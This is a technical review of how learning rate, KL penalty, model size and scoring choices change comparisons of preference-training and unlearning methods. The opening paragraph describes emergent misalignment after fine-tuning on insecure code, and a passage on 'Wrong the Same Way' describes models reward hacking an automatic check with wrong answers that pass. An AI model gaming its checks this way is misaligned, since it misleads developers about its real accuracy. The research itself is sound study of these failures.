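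The same issue arises with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour spreads to others. Fraser and colleagues describe 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned on a range of unrelated queries. Adding ordinary data or a KL penalty might limit the spread, but the learning rate and the number of epochs also affect how far the weights move, so a remedy that works at one learning rate may fail at a higher one. Tests that use only prompts unlike the training data may also miss harm that appears only when prompts resemble it.

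## Preference training: KL penalty, learning rate, algorithm and model size

Whether a KL penalty helps can depend on the learning rate and the rest of the training setup. Most of the evidence comes from preference training, the stage in which RLHF or DPO trains a model to give answers people prefer. These experiments usually measure the quality of summaries, chat answers or mathematics, and few measure refusals or harmful answers.

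### The penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization without paying for human labels. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then trained a language model against a proxy. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could see when the gold score stopped rising with the proxy score.

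The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the RLHF runs fitted the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. One value of a fitted all sizes of reward model, while b changed with size. Larger reward models gave better gold scores, which with a fixed means a smaller b and a later peak. To take made-up ratios, if a/b rose from 2 to 3, the best KL divergence would rise from about 7 to about 55. A KL penalty that suits a small reward model may therefore be far too strong for a large one.

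The amount of preference data should matter in a similar way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied it without identifying an explicit law. They did find a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size stayed close to chance, so a larger reward model made little difference.

In one set of runs, the team varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other RLHF experiments.

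Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used the default settings of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. An explicit penalty may have added little because PPO was already slowing that drift. The runs do not show what the penalty would do with a higher learning rate or looser limits on each update.

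A KL penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic check accepts or rejects answers, and a model can "hack" the check by producing wrong answers that pass. Among the answers that pass, the penalty keeps the mix of right and hacked ones close to the original model's. In one condition, training without a penalty suppressed hacking. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. Where training would otherwise increase hacking, the penalty should help. A β chosen from a sweep in only one of these conditions would therefore be wrong for the other.

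### Replacing the penalty with an entropy term

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested a reward for entropy as a substitute for the KL penalty. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Rewarding it discourages the model from settling on a few answers and doesn't require a reference model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries.

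| Model size | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy term, 10⁻⁶ | KL penalty, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy term, 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Not run | Stable |
| 2.8 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Not run | Over-optimized |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Not run | Stable |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, training the smallest model was just as stable with the entropy coefficient set to zero, so the low learning rate was preventing over-optimization, not the entropy term. At 10⁻⁶, where the learning rate was no longer low enough to do this, the KL penalty limited over-optimization but the entropy term did not. A study that tested the smallest model only at 10⁻⁷ could therefore have wrongly concluded that the entropy term is an adequate substitute for the KL penalty.

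This looks like a strong interaction between the learning rate and the type of restraint, but no model was run with the KL constraint at 10⁻⁷, only at 10⁻⁶. Those runs would probably also have been stable at 10⁻⁷, but they might have learned too slowly to be useful, in which case the entropy term could have done better. The experiment shows that the entropy term fails at the higher rate, but leaves open which restraint is better at the lower one.

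Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to the entropy reward not limiting how far a model drifts. The KL penalty grows with distance and pulls the model back, whereas the entropy reward grows when the model gives its answers less probability. To test this explanation, they reversed the sign and penalised entropy instead. The smallest model then trained stably at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and 0.2 or more stalled learning. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement, even at lower learning rates. Tightening PPO's limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 also didn't help when that model trained with the original entropy reward.

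The middle model's failure is odd because models on either side of it were stable at 10⁻⁷. Each configuration had only one seed, but a single unlucky run is an implausible explanation because the middle model failed at all six entropy coefficients. A poor reward model or starting point could still have affected all six runs. The result is therefore only weak evidence for a general effect of size, though it is a reason to test each size separately.

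The same team found a similar pattern in SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. SimPO trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) than the other answer, by a set margin. On the smallest Pythia model, SimPO over-optimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ whatever the margin, although this rate is known to work for DPO. It did much better at 2×10⁻⁷. A comparison of the two methods at 10⁻⁶ would therefore have measured mainly how well that rate suited DPO.

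### A lead that held at every KL strength

Some conclusions survive a change in the KL penalty. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured energy loss, the drop in the total size of the signals from the input to the output of a model's final layer. They found that it rises sharply when the model exploits its reward model. Their method, EPPO, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on that rise.

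The experiment compared EPPO with ordinary PPO at five KL penalty strengths on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, and the table shows the share of comparisons that EPPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| KL strength of the rival | Chat: won / lost | Chat: lead | Summaries: won / lost | Summaries: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65% / 16% | 49 | 64% / 13% | 51 |
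| 0.001 | 56% / 17% | 39 | 63% / 15% | 48 |
| 0.01 | 51% / 20% | 31 | 61% / 16% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 58% / 18% | 40 | 57% / 18% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 60% / 17% | 43 | 63% / 14% | 49 |

EPPO led in all ten comparisons, but the size of its lead varied with the KL strength, from 31 to 49 points in chat and from 39 to 51 in summaries. For their headline results, Miao and colleagues used the KL strengths that worked best for the rival, 0.01 in chat and 0.1 in summaries. If they had used 0.0001 for chat, the lead would have looked more than 50% larger.

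This makes the comparison fair with respect to one setting, but every run used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, and the entropy experiments make it risky to assume that the lead holds at other rates. The results also depended on the model. On a test of harmlessness, EPPO beat KL-constrained PPO by 25 points on the Llama model above but only by 2 points (36% against 34%) on a Mistral model. For safety research, testing combinations of KL strength and model on that test would be more informative than varying either alone.

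*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a similar check. It swept the KL strength for a competing method on a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, and its own method still reached the highest peak gold score. Another of its baselines, an ensemble that combines several reward models and lowers the score when they disagree, may be weaker than it should be. The ensemble had a win rate of about 6% on summaries, against 60% for the proposed method. In Miao and colleagues' tests on the same summarisation task, the same kind of ensemble came much closer, losing to EPPO by 40% to 24%. The models and opponents differ, so the two results need not conflict, but such a low win rate is a reason to check the baseline's settings.

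Developers can also change the KL penalty during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed β with a schedule that divided β by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. The schedule did notably better. Resetting the reference model between rounds, so that the penalty measured distance from the latest version, did better still. In theory, the schedule and the resets have the same best final model if every round finishes, so the difference between them must come from the path training takes. A sweep of fixed β values with a fixed reference model would miss both improvements.

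### DPO against PPO

DPO and related methods have often beaten PPO on academic benchmarks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reversed this ranking by tuning PPO more carefully, which suggests that earlier comparisons used a weak baseline.

It also gives a reason why tuning might not make the two methods equivalent. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model never gives the third. People prefer the first answer to the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two, and it reaches its minimum when the second answer's probability falls to zero, however the remaining probability is split between the first and third. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss. PPO with a KL penalty would give the first answer every time. It would never give the third, because the penalty is infinite for any answer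 that the reference model never gives.

Changing β doesn't remove this difference, since the DPO loss ignores the third answer at any β. The example is idealised, because real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, but it shows that the same β can restrain a model under one algorithm and not the other. Comparing DPO and PPO at equal β is therefore no fairer than comparing them at equal learning rates.

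*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) varied both the preference data and the algorithm, and found that better data improved results more than the choice of algorithm did. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025) summarises that line of work as finding that PPO had a slight lead on several benchmarks, with limited exploration of the settings.

### Seventeen algorithms on one grid

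Spangher and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they tested all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three weights on the KL term and three values of one setting specific to that algorithm. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on two tasks. One was summarising Reddit posts, with either a learned reward model or a rule-based reward, and the other was holding helpful and harmless conversations.

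In this design, the learning rate and the KL weight are nuisance hyperparameters tuned together for each algorithm, which avoids the worst faults of a one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) comparison. The table shows how often the best version of each of four algorithms beat the pre-RLHF model, according to a smaller and a larger judge.

| Algorithm | Summaries, smaller judge | Conversations, smaller judge | Summaries, larger judge | Conversations, larger judge |
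|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |

IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss, and GRPO is a simplified relative of PPO. With the smaller judge, IPO's win rate is 4 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 19 points lower on conversations, an interaction of 23 points between algorithm and task. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the interaction has a standard error of about 7 points if the four win rates are independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the interaction. But IPO's lead on summaries is small enough to be chance, and the larger judge scored the two equally there. The evidence supports a large drop for IPO on conversations, but not a change in which algorithm is better.

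Spangher and colleagues estimated that their judge was right 70% of the time. If its error rate was the same for every algorithm and in both directions, the measured differences between algorithms would be 40% of the true ones. Small gaps in the table could therefore reflect larger true gaps, and an algorithm whose answers the judge was more likely to misjudge could move several places in the ranking.

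PPO trails DPO in all four columns, the opposite of the 2024 result, but the two studies could both be right. The version of DPO in the larger study gathers new preferences during training, which ordinary DPO does not. Also, the grid for PPO varied only the learning rate, the KL weight and the temperature, which controls how varied the sampled answers are. If PPO's performance depends on something else, such as the batch size, then trying 27 combinations for each algorithm did not tune them equally well.

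The best learning rate was often 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the grid, so some algorithms might have done better with a lower one. The researchers also picked the best runs partly by reward, although some models received high rewards for degenerate, repetitive output.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that the two shared settings, learning rate and KL weight, interact. In their view, developers can either use a low learning rate or hold the model close to its starting point with a strong KL penalty, and doing both may constrain it too much. Their results offer little support for this, since DPO did best with the lowest learning rate and the strongest KL weight on two of the three combinations of task and reward. The study reports only the best settings, so readers cannot test the idea further.

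### Model size and safety training

In 2022, two studies from Anthropic gave early evidence that the effect of RLHF depends on model size. In one of them, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard capability tests but maintained or improved those of large models. A team's conclusion about whether safety training reduces capability would therefore have depended on the size of the models it tested.

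In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues ran one of the few factorial experiments on safety training that measured a safety outcome. They crossed three model sizes with four types of model: a plain language model; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that generated several answers and kept the least harmful; and one trained with RLHF. People then tried to make each model behave badly. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. Because of this interaction, testing only the smallest models would have understated what RLHF could do.

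Differences in tuning can also look like effects of model size. In Mahadik and colleagues' DPO grids, the estimated best learning rate for chat quality rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then declined up to 14 billion. The best rate also depended on the outcome measured, and for the 4-billion-parameter model it was five times as high for a set of standard tests (2×10⁻⁶) as for chat quality (4×10⁻⁷).

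Small models can also make the measurement unreliable. Two judge models ranked the same nine combinations of learning rate and β almost identically at every model size from 1.7 billion parameters up, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27. A team that tuned on the smallest model to save money could end up with different settings depending on which judge it used.

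### A ranking that reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion weights

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026; not the Li who studied engineering experiments) makes the most dramatic claim about model size. Li wrote a common framework for 51 training algorithms, so that differences in code could not affect the comparison, and tested eight of them by training Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the models' own answers.

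The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems for supervised fine-tuning and four preference methods. KTO is a variant of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The models with up to 3 billion weights used full fine-tuning, and the largest used low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
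| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

Of the five algorithms, SimPO ranks last at 1.5 billion weights and first at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning drops from first to last. SimPO goes from 15.7 points behind supervised fine-tuning to 9.4 ahead, an interaction of 25 points. Li attributes the change to model scale and calls it a complete reversal, although IPO stays ahead of KTO at both sizes. If scale is the cause, small experiments could mislead researchers choosing an algorithm for a larger model.

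SGRPO, a form of GRPO that learns from newly generated answers, scored highest at 1.5 billion weights, with 58.0%. Li did not run it at 3 or 7 billion, so the experiment doesn't show whether its lead would also disappear at those sizes.

### One learning rate for every method

Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method at every size. At that rate, SimPO over-optimized on Çağatan and Akgün's smallest model, which is close in size to the Qwen model where SimPO came last. SimPO's poor result there may reflect the learning rate more than the method.

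SimPO's other settings also look unfavourable. With a target margin of γ, its loss for one pair is

−log σ(βm − γ)

where m is the difference between the two answers in average log-probability per token. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the expression in brackets reaches zero only when m is 0.5/0.1 = 5. At that point, a typical token of the preferred answer would be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as one of the rejected answer. The size of the gradient is proportional to σ(γ − βm), which falls only from 0.62 at m = 0 to 0.60 at m = 1, so training keeps pushing the answers apart at almost full strength. DPO also had a β of 0.1, but its margin adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens instead of averaging them. Its gradient therefore fades much sooner. Using the same β for both treats them equally in name only.

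At 7 billion weights, the learning rate may instead have been too low. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and plain LoRA's best rate in Lee and colleagues' Gemma runs was more than 600 times Li's. Supervised fine-tuning improved Li's largest model by only 0.6 points, possibly because the training barely changed it. With a higher rate, supervised fine-tuning might have ranked much higher.

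### The missing cell

Since only the largest models used LoRA, the reversal could come from LoRA instead of size. Li addresses this with what the paper calls a 2×2 factorial, which crosses LoRA and full fine-tuning with models of 3 and 7 billion weights. But full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model did not fit on the available hardware, so Li tests only three of the four combinations.

At 3 billion weights, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made little difference, and Li infers that it would not matter at 7 billion either. This assumes that LoRA and model size do not interact, which the missing cell would test.

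The LoRA results at 3 billion weights are still the best evidence that tuning doesn't explain SimPO's poor result. If gentler training were enough to fix SimPO, LoRA should have helped there too, but SimPO scored 6.9% with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. These results should be checked, though, because the LoRA scores for both SimPO and supervised fine-tuning match those of the original full fine-tuning runs to two decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained models.

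A training run took about 12 minutes at 3 billion weights and about 330 minutes at 7 billion, on one processor in both cases. A model with 2.3 times as many weights should not take 27 times as long to train unless something else changed. The larger model could have filled the memory, so that data had to be moved in and out, or it could have been trained for more steps.

### Answer format

In Li's main scores, an answer counts as correct only if it appears in the expected format. Li also reports a lenient score that includes correct numbers in other formats. The table compares the two scores for the original run of each method.

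| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, lenient | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the lenient scoring rule, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, 0.7 points (nine problems) ahead of supervised fine-tuning. The evidence for its rise from last to first therefore depends on the scoring rule. Li acknowledges that format drives the reversal and suggests that larger models trained without a reference model learn formatting better. Better formatting may be useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model is better at mathematics. The lenient rule also makes errors, since it can extract the wrong number from a response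 and mark a correct answer as wrong.

A smaller reversal, between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, appears under both strict and lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, supervised fine-tuning beats DPO by 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trails it by 7.4 at 7 billion. Under lenient scoring, it leads by 5.8 points at the smaller size and trails by 4.7 at the larger. The interaction between algorithm and model size is between 10 and 11 points either way, so format does not explain it, though the low learning rate for LoRA still might.

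At 3 billion parameters, whether training appears to help depends on the scoring rule. Supervised fine-tuning raised the untrained model's score from 10.7% to 18.0% under strict scoring but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under lenient scoring. DPO and SimPO also lowered the lenient score, by 20 and 22 points.

None of the runs tested refusals or harmful answers, so even a confirmed reversal in mathematics would not establish one in safety. The format problem would probably affect safety evaluations too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judge marked one-word replies as harmful, so a method that changes how a model phrases its answers could rise or fall in a safety ranking because of the phrasing.

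### Repeated runs that were not repeats

Li found that the seed had no effect in most of the original runs. The framework passed it to the data loader incorrectly, so these runs all trained on the examples in the same order, and "repeated" runs produced identical models. This fault explains the reported spread of zero for the 7-billion-parameter models, which Li did not retrain.

In new runs at 1.5 billion weights, with three working seeds, the five methods ranked in the same order as before, but some scores changed. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and all three of its new runs scored below the original. At 3 billion weights, two DPO runs differed by 4 points. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion weights could easily be chance, but its 9-point lead over supervised fine-tuning under strict scoring is harder to dismiss as chance.

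Li also compared 20 preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and found that none significantly beat plain DPO after correcting for 19 tests. The best alternative, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If another method varied as much, it would have to be roughly 8 points better for the experiment to detect the difference 80% of the time. The result therefore does not show that the methods are equally good, particularly as Li did not tune them individually. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods reached exactly the same final loss under all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in their scores.

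The evidence for a second claimed reversal is even weaker. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, SimPO moved from last to second among five methods and SGRPO from first to fourth. But all five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a range smaller than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 points), so their order on MATH carries almost no information.

Li uses these results to rank developers' choices by their effect, with about 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training and 1 for the loss function. The figure for size mostly reflects how good the models were before this training began. The figure for the loss function is something like an average of an effect that varies greatly with model size. In Li's strict scores, switching from DPO to SimPO lowers the score by 10 points at 1.5 billion weights and raises it by 2 at 7 billion.

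## Unlearning: comparisons that depend on tuning

Unlearning methods are harder to compare than preference methods because researchers must judge each one on two outcomes that usually conflict: how much of the forget set the model loses and how much else it keeps. Nearly every training setting shifts the balance between the two, so tuning alone can raise or lower a method's ranking.

### The objective and its settings

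The standard objective to minimise is

L = −(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set)

The loss for an answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Lowering L makes forget-set answers less likely and retain-set answers more likely, and λ sets the weight on retention. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two average losses, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

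ηg_f − ηλg_r

Over T steps at learning rate η, the effect of the forgetting loss grows roughly with ηT and that of the retention loss, weighted by λ, with ηλT, so the final model depends on η, λ and T together. AdamW rescales each update, so λ mostly changes the direction of a step and η its length, but the final model still depends on all three.

Some methods replace the retain loss with the KL divergence from the original model on the retain set, which makes the effect of its weight λ depend on the learning rate and the number of steps. At the start the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first update is therefore the same at λ = 1 and λ = 100. λ starts to matter only once the model has moved, so a sweep of λ with a low learning rate and few steps could wrongly suggest that it has no effect.

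### Methods and benchmarks

Most comparisons include some of these methods:

- Gradient difference uses the objective above as it stands. Gradient ascent is the same method without the retain term.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the part of DPO that concerns rejected answers, so its push to forget fades as an answer becomes less likely.
- SimNPO drops NPO's reference model and averages the log-probability over tokens, much as SimPO does with DPO.
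- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal signals for forget-set text towards a random direction and holds those for retain-set text near their original values.

NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update for each answer by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p_ref)^β, and p and p_ref are the current and original models' probabilities of that answer. This weight starts at 1, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.5, the weight falls to about 0.013 when log p has dropped by 10. For a 30-token answer, a drop of that size requires only a 28% decrease in the typical token's probability.

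In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tracked this weight in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who scored training examples by risk.) The weight fell to nearly zero soon after the first of five epochs, and the model changed little after that. Gradient ascent has no such weight to shrink its updates, and its loss has no lower limit, so extra epochs should matter much more under gradient ascent than under NPO.

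Three benchmarks dominate unlearning research. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

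Settings tuned on one TOFU forget set may not transfer to another. With the same batch size and number of epochs, the 10% set gives up to ten times as many updates as the 1% set, so the same learning rate and λ can be too weak for the 1% set and too strong for the 10% set.

### Sensitive settings and a misleading loss

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, argue that much of the practical effort of unlearning goes into repeated tuning. They report that small changes in settings such as β can change performance a lot, and that the best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. In their illustration, finding a good configuration took up to seven rounds of tuning, and a new model or dataset required another six. When the team moved from TOFU to WMDP and MUSE, though, starting from the TOFU settings was generally quicker than starting from scratch.

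The training loss gives little help with the search. Yang and colleagues followed a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU's 10% forget set, varying the seed and the learning rate. They scored each model by

100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

where F measures how much forget-set text the model can still reproduce and R how much retain-set text. Lower scores are better. A model that forgets nothing scores 100, and so does one that forgets everything, including what it should keep. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while this score first improved and then worsened. A developer who trains until the loss stops falling, or picks the run with the lowest loss, may therefore choose a model that has gone well past the best point.

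The team's remedy is to mix the weights of the original model with those of two unlearned models and search for the best mixture. The ranking of unlearning methods sometimes depended on whether tuning stopped before this step. After seven rounds of tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO beat gradient difference by 6.19 to 5.64 on a combined score for forgetting and retention. After mixing, gradient difference led by 7.78 to 7.29. It also overtook NPO on two of the five other models and had already led on the remaining three. However, NPO still scored much higher on the 3-billion-parameter model, by 5.35 to 2.15, when a judge model rated the fluency and relevance of the answers.

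### How privacy changes the ranking

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a common framework for unlearning research, and used it to compare eight methods on TOFU's 10% forget set with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They allowed 27 tuning trials per method, although the grid they list for gradient difference has only 20 combinations. Each grid crossed the learning rate with the method's other settings. For each method, they kept the version with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, an average that is low if either part is low.

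They then ranked the chosen models with and without a third measure, privacy. The privacy measure compares a model's behaviour with that of a model trained without the forget set, to test whether an outsider could tell that the first model had seen that data. The table shows four of the methods. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall, with privacy | Overall, without privacy |
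|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Adding privacy to the measure moves gradient difference from first to last among the eight methods and SimNPO from sixth to first. Both rankings use the same trained models, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in measure.

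The model trained without the forget set scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because some answers are easy to guess or share common phrasing. Gradient difference's score of 0.97 therefore means that it made the model avoid these answers far more than a model that had never seen them would. If the formula left out privacy, it would give the untouched model about 0.47, well below gradient difference's 0.87, so the ranking would reward methods for suppressing answers too much.

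The ranking with privacy is also biased, because Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the tuning. Measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. Tuning without privacy is therefore realistic, but it favours aggressive versions of each method, which the final ranking then penalises. A gentler version of gradient difference, perhaps one already among the trials, might have done much better. SimNPO lost little when privacy counted because its chosen version showed about as much forgetting as the untouched model.

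### Comparing methods at equal retention

Wang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by equalising retention. They measured forgetting by extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete without help. If a model needs the first five words of a 20-word answer before it can reproduce the other 15, its extraction strength is 0.75. After unlearning, they mixed the original and unlearned weights:

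mixed weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

They chose the largest α that kept about 90% of the original extraction strength on retained data (95% for a smaller model, Phi-1.5), then compared how much of the forget set remained. On the 5% forget set, for example, a Llama model unlearned with NPO had an extraction strength of 0.50 on retained data and 0.09 on the forget set before this adjustment. Gradient ascent with a KL retain term gave 0.20 and 0.00. Gradient ascent removed more of the forget set but also did more damage to retained data, so neither method was clearly better.

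After calibration, the Llama model had these extraction strengths on the forget set, where lower is better:

| Method | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

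Gradient ascent with a KL term beat NPO at all three sizes, though only by 0.015 at 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers had been too quick to dismiss older methods based on gradient ascent, which do well if their retain term has a suitable weight. On Phi-1.5, however, NPO was clearly ahead at 1% and 10% and level at 5%.

The ranking of methods also depends on the required level of retention. Wang and colleagues say the ranking on the 5% set stays the same when this level changes, but their figures for the Llama model contradict this. Plain gradient ascent is third of six methods when the mixed model must keep 40% of its original retention, and last when it must keep 90%. NPO moves from fourth to second. This is partly because NPO's model kept much more than the required 40%, so the methods were not compared at equal retention at that level.

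Dorna and colleagues agree that extraction strength is a good measure, and it ranked best overall of the 12 they tested for detecting knowledge and for staying reliable when someone compresses or retrains the model. They object to using it alone because it cannot reveal overshooting. A model that answers forget-set questions with gibberish would get an excellent score. They also say the field has not settled which measures researchers may use for tuning and which they should keep for the final comparison, and they acknowledge that their own benchmark shares some of these limits.

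### What each tuning practice favours

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Li team that built the small refusal dataset) propose two methods in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that suppress both the answer to be forgotten and the model's own most likely alternatives to it. On each benchmark, they used the same learning rate for every method, much like most papers in the LoRA audit. They searched 7 values of λ for gradient difference, 12 combinations of settings for NPO, 21 for RMU and 25 for each of their own methods.

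They did not tune gradient ascent, because its only settings are those of the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. But those settings determine how far gradient ascent changes the model, since it has no retain term and its updates do not weaken as training continues. In their example, the model answered every question by repeating the word "always". Leaving the method untuned biases the comparison against it, and the example cannot show whether a lower learning rate or fewer steps would have prevented the collapse. The paper's main rankings are unaffected because they exclude gradient ascent.

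The unequal searches favour the new methods, partly through luck. If every setting were equally good and results varied only by chance, the best of 25 runs would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of 7. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the advantage would be about 0.01. On TOFU's 10% set with the smallest Llama model, the better of the new methods scored 0.61 and gradient difference scored 0.52, so an advantage of 0.01 would explain little of the gap. It would explain more of the lead over NPO, which was only 0.01 to 0.03 across three model sizes.

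A fixed learning rate could have a larger effect. On the same model and forget set, Li and colleagues ranked gradient difference below NPO (0.52 against 0.58), while Dorna and colleagues ranked it above NPO (0.87 against 0.69) on a score that leaves out privacy. The two teams scale their scores differently, but both also report results for a model that never saw the forget set. Gradient difference scored lower on forgetting than that model in Li and colleagues' test (0.49 against 0.58) and far higher in Dorna and colleagues' (0.97 against 0.31), so the two studies tested the method at very different strengths. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues used only a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while Dorna and colleagues tried rates up to five times as high.

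The fixed rate also makes differences between models hard to interpret. On the 1% forget set, RMU ranked second among Li and colleagues' five baselines on the 1-billion-parameter model, last on the 3-billion model and first on the 8-billion model. A real effect of size would probably not lower RMU's rank and then raise it, so its settings may have suited the 3-billion model badly, or the result may be chance.

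Another practice is to tune a baseline, keep its settings and then add a new term with its own weight. The new method is at a disadvantage because the settings were chosen for the baseline, but it also benefits from tuning the extra weight. If the search includes a weight of zero, the new method cannot score worse than the baseline on the measure used for tuning.

*UnlearningSoup* has a similar built-in advantage. One of its procedures starts from the best tuned model and mixes in others only if the score does not fall, so a gain on that score is weak evidence for the procedure. Its gains of 0.6% to 32% on the broader combined score are more informative.

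Reusing an old learning rate on a new benchmark biases the comparison between methods, in a direction that depends on whether the rate is too high or too low. Li and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for TOFU and MUSE but 4×10⁻⁶ for WMDP. A rate that is too high should hurt gradient ascent and gradient difference most, because their forgetting gradients don't shrink the way NPO's do. If the rate is too low, every method forgets too little, and the most aggressive one looks best.

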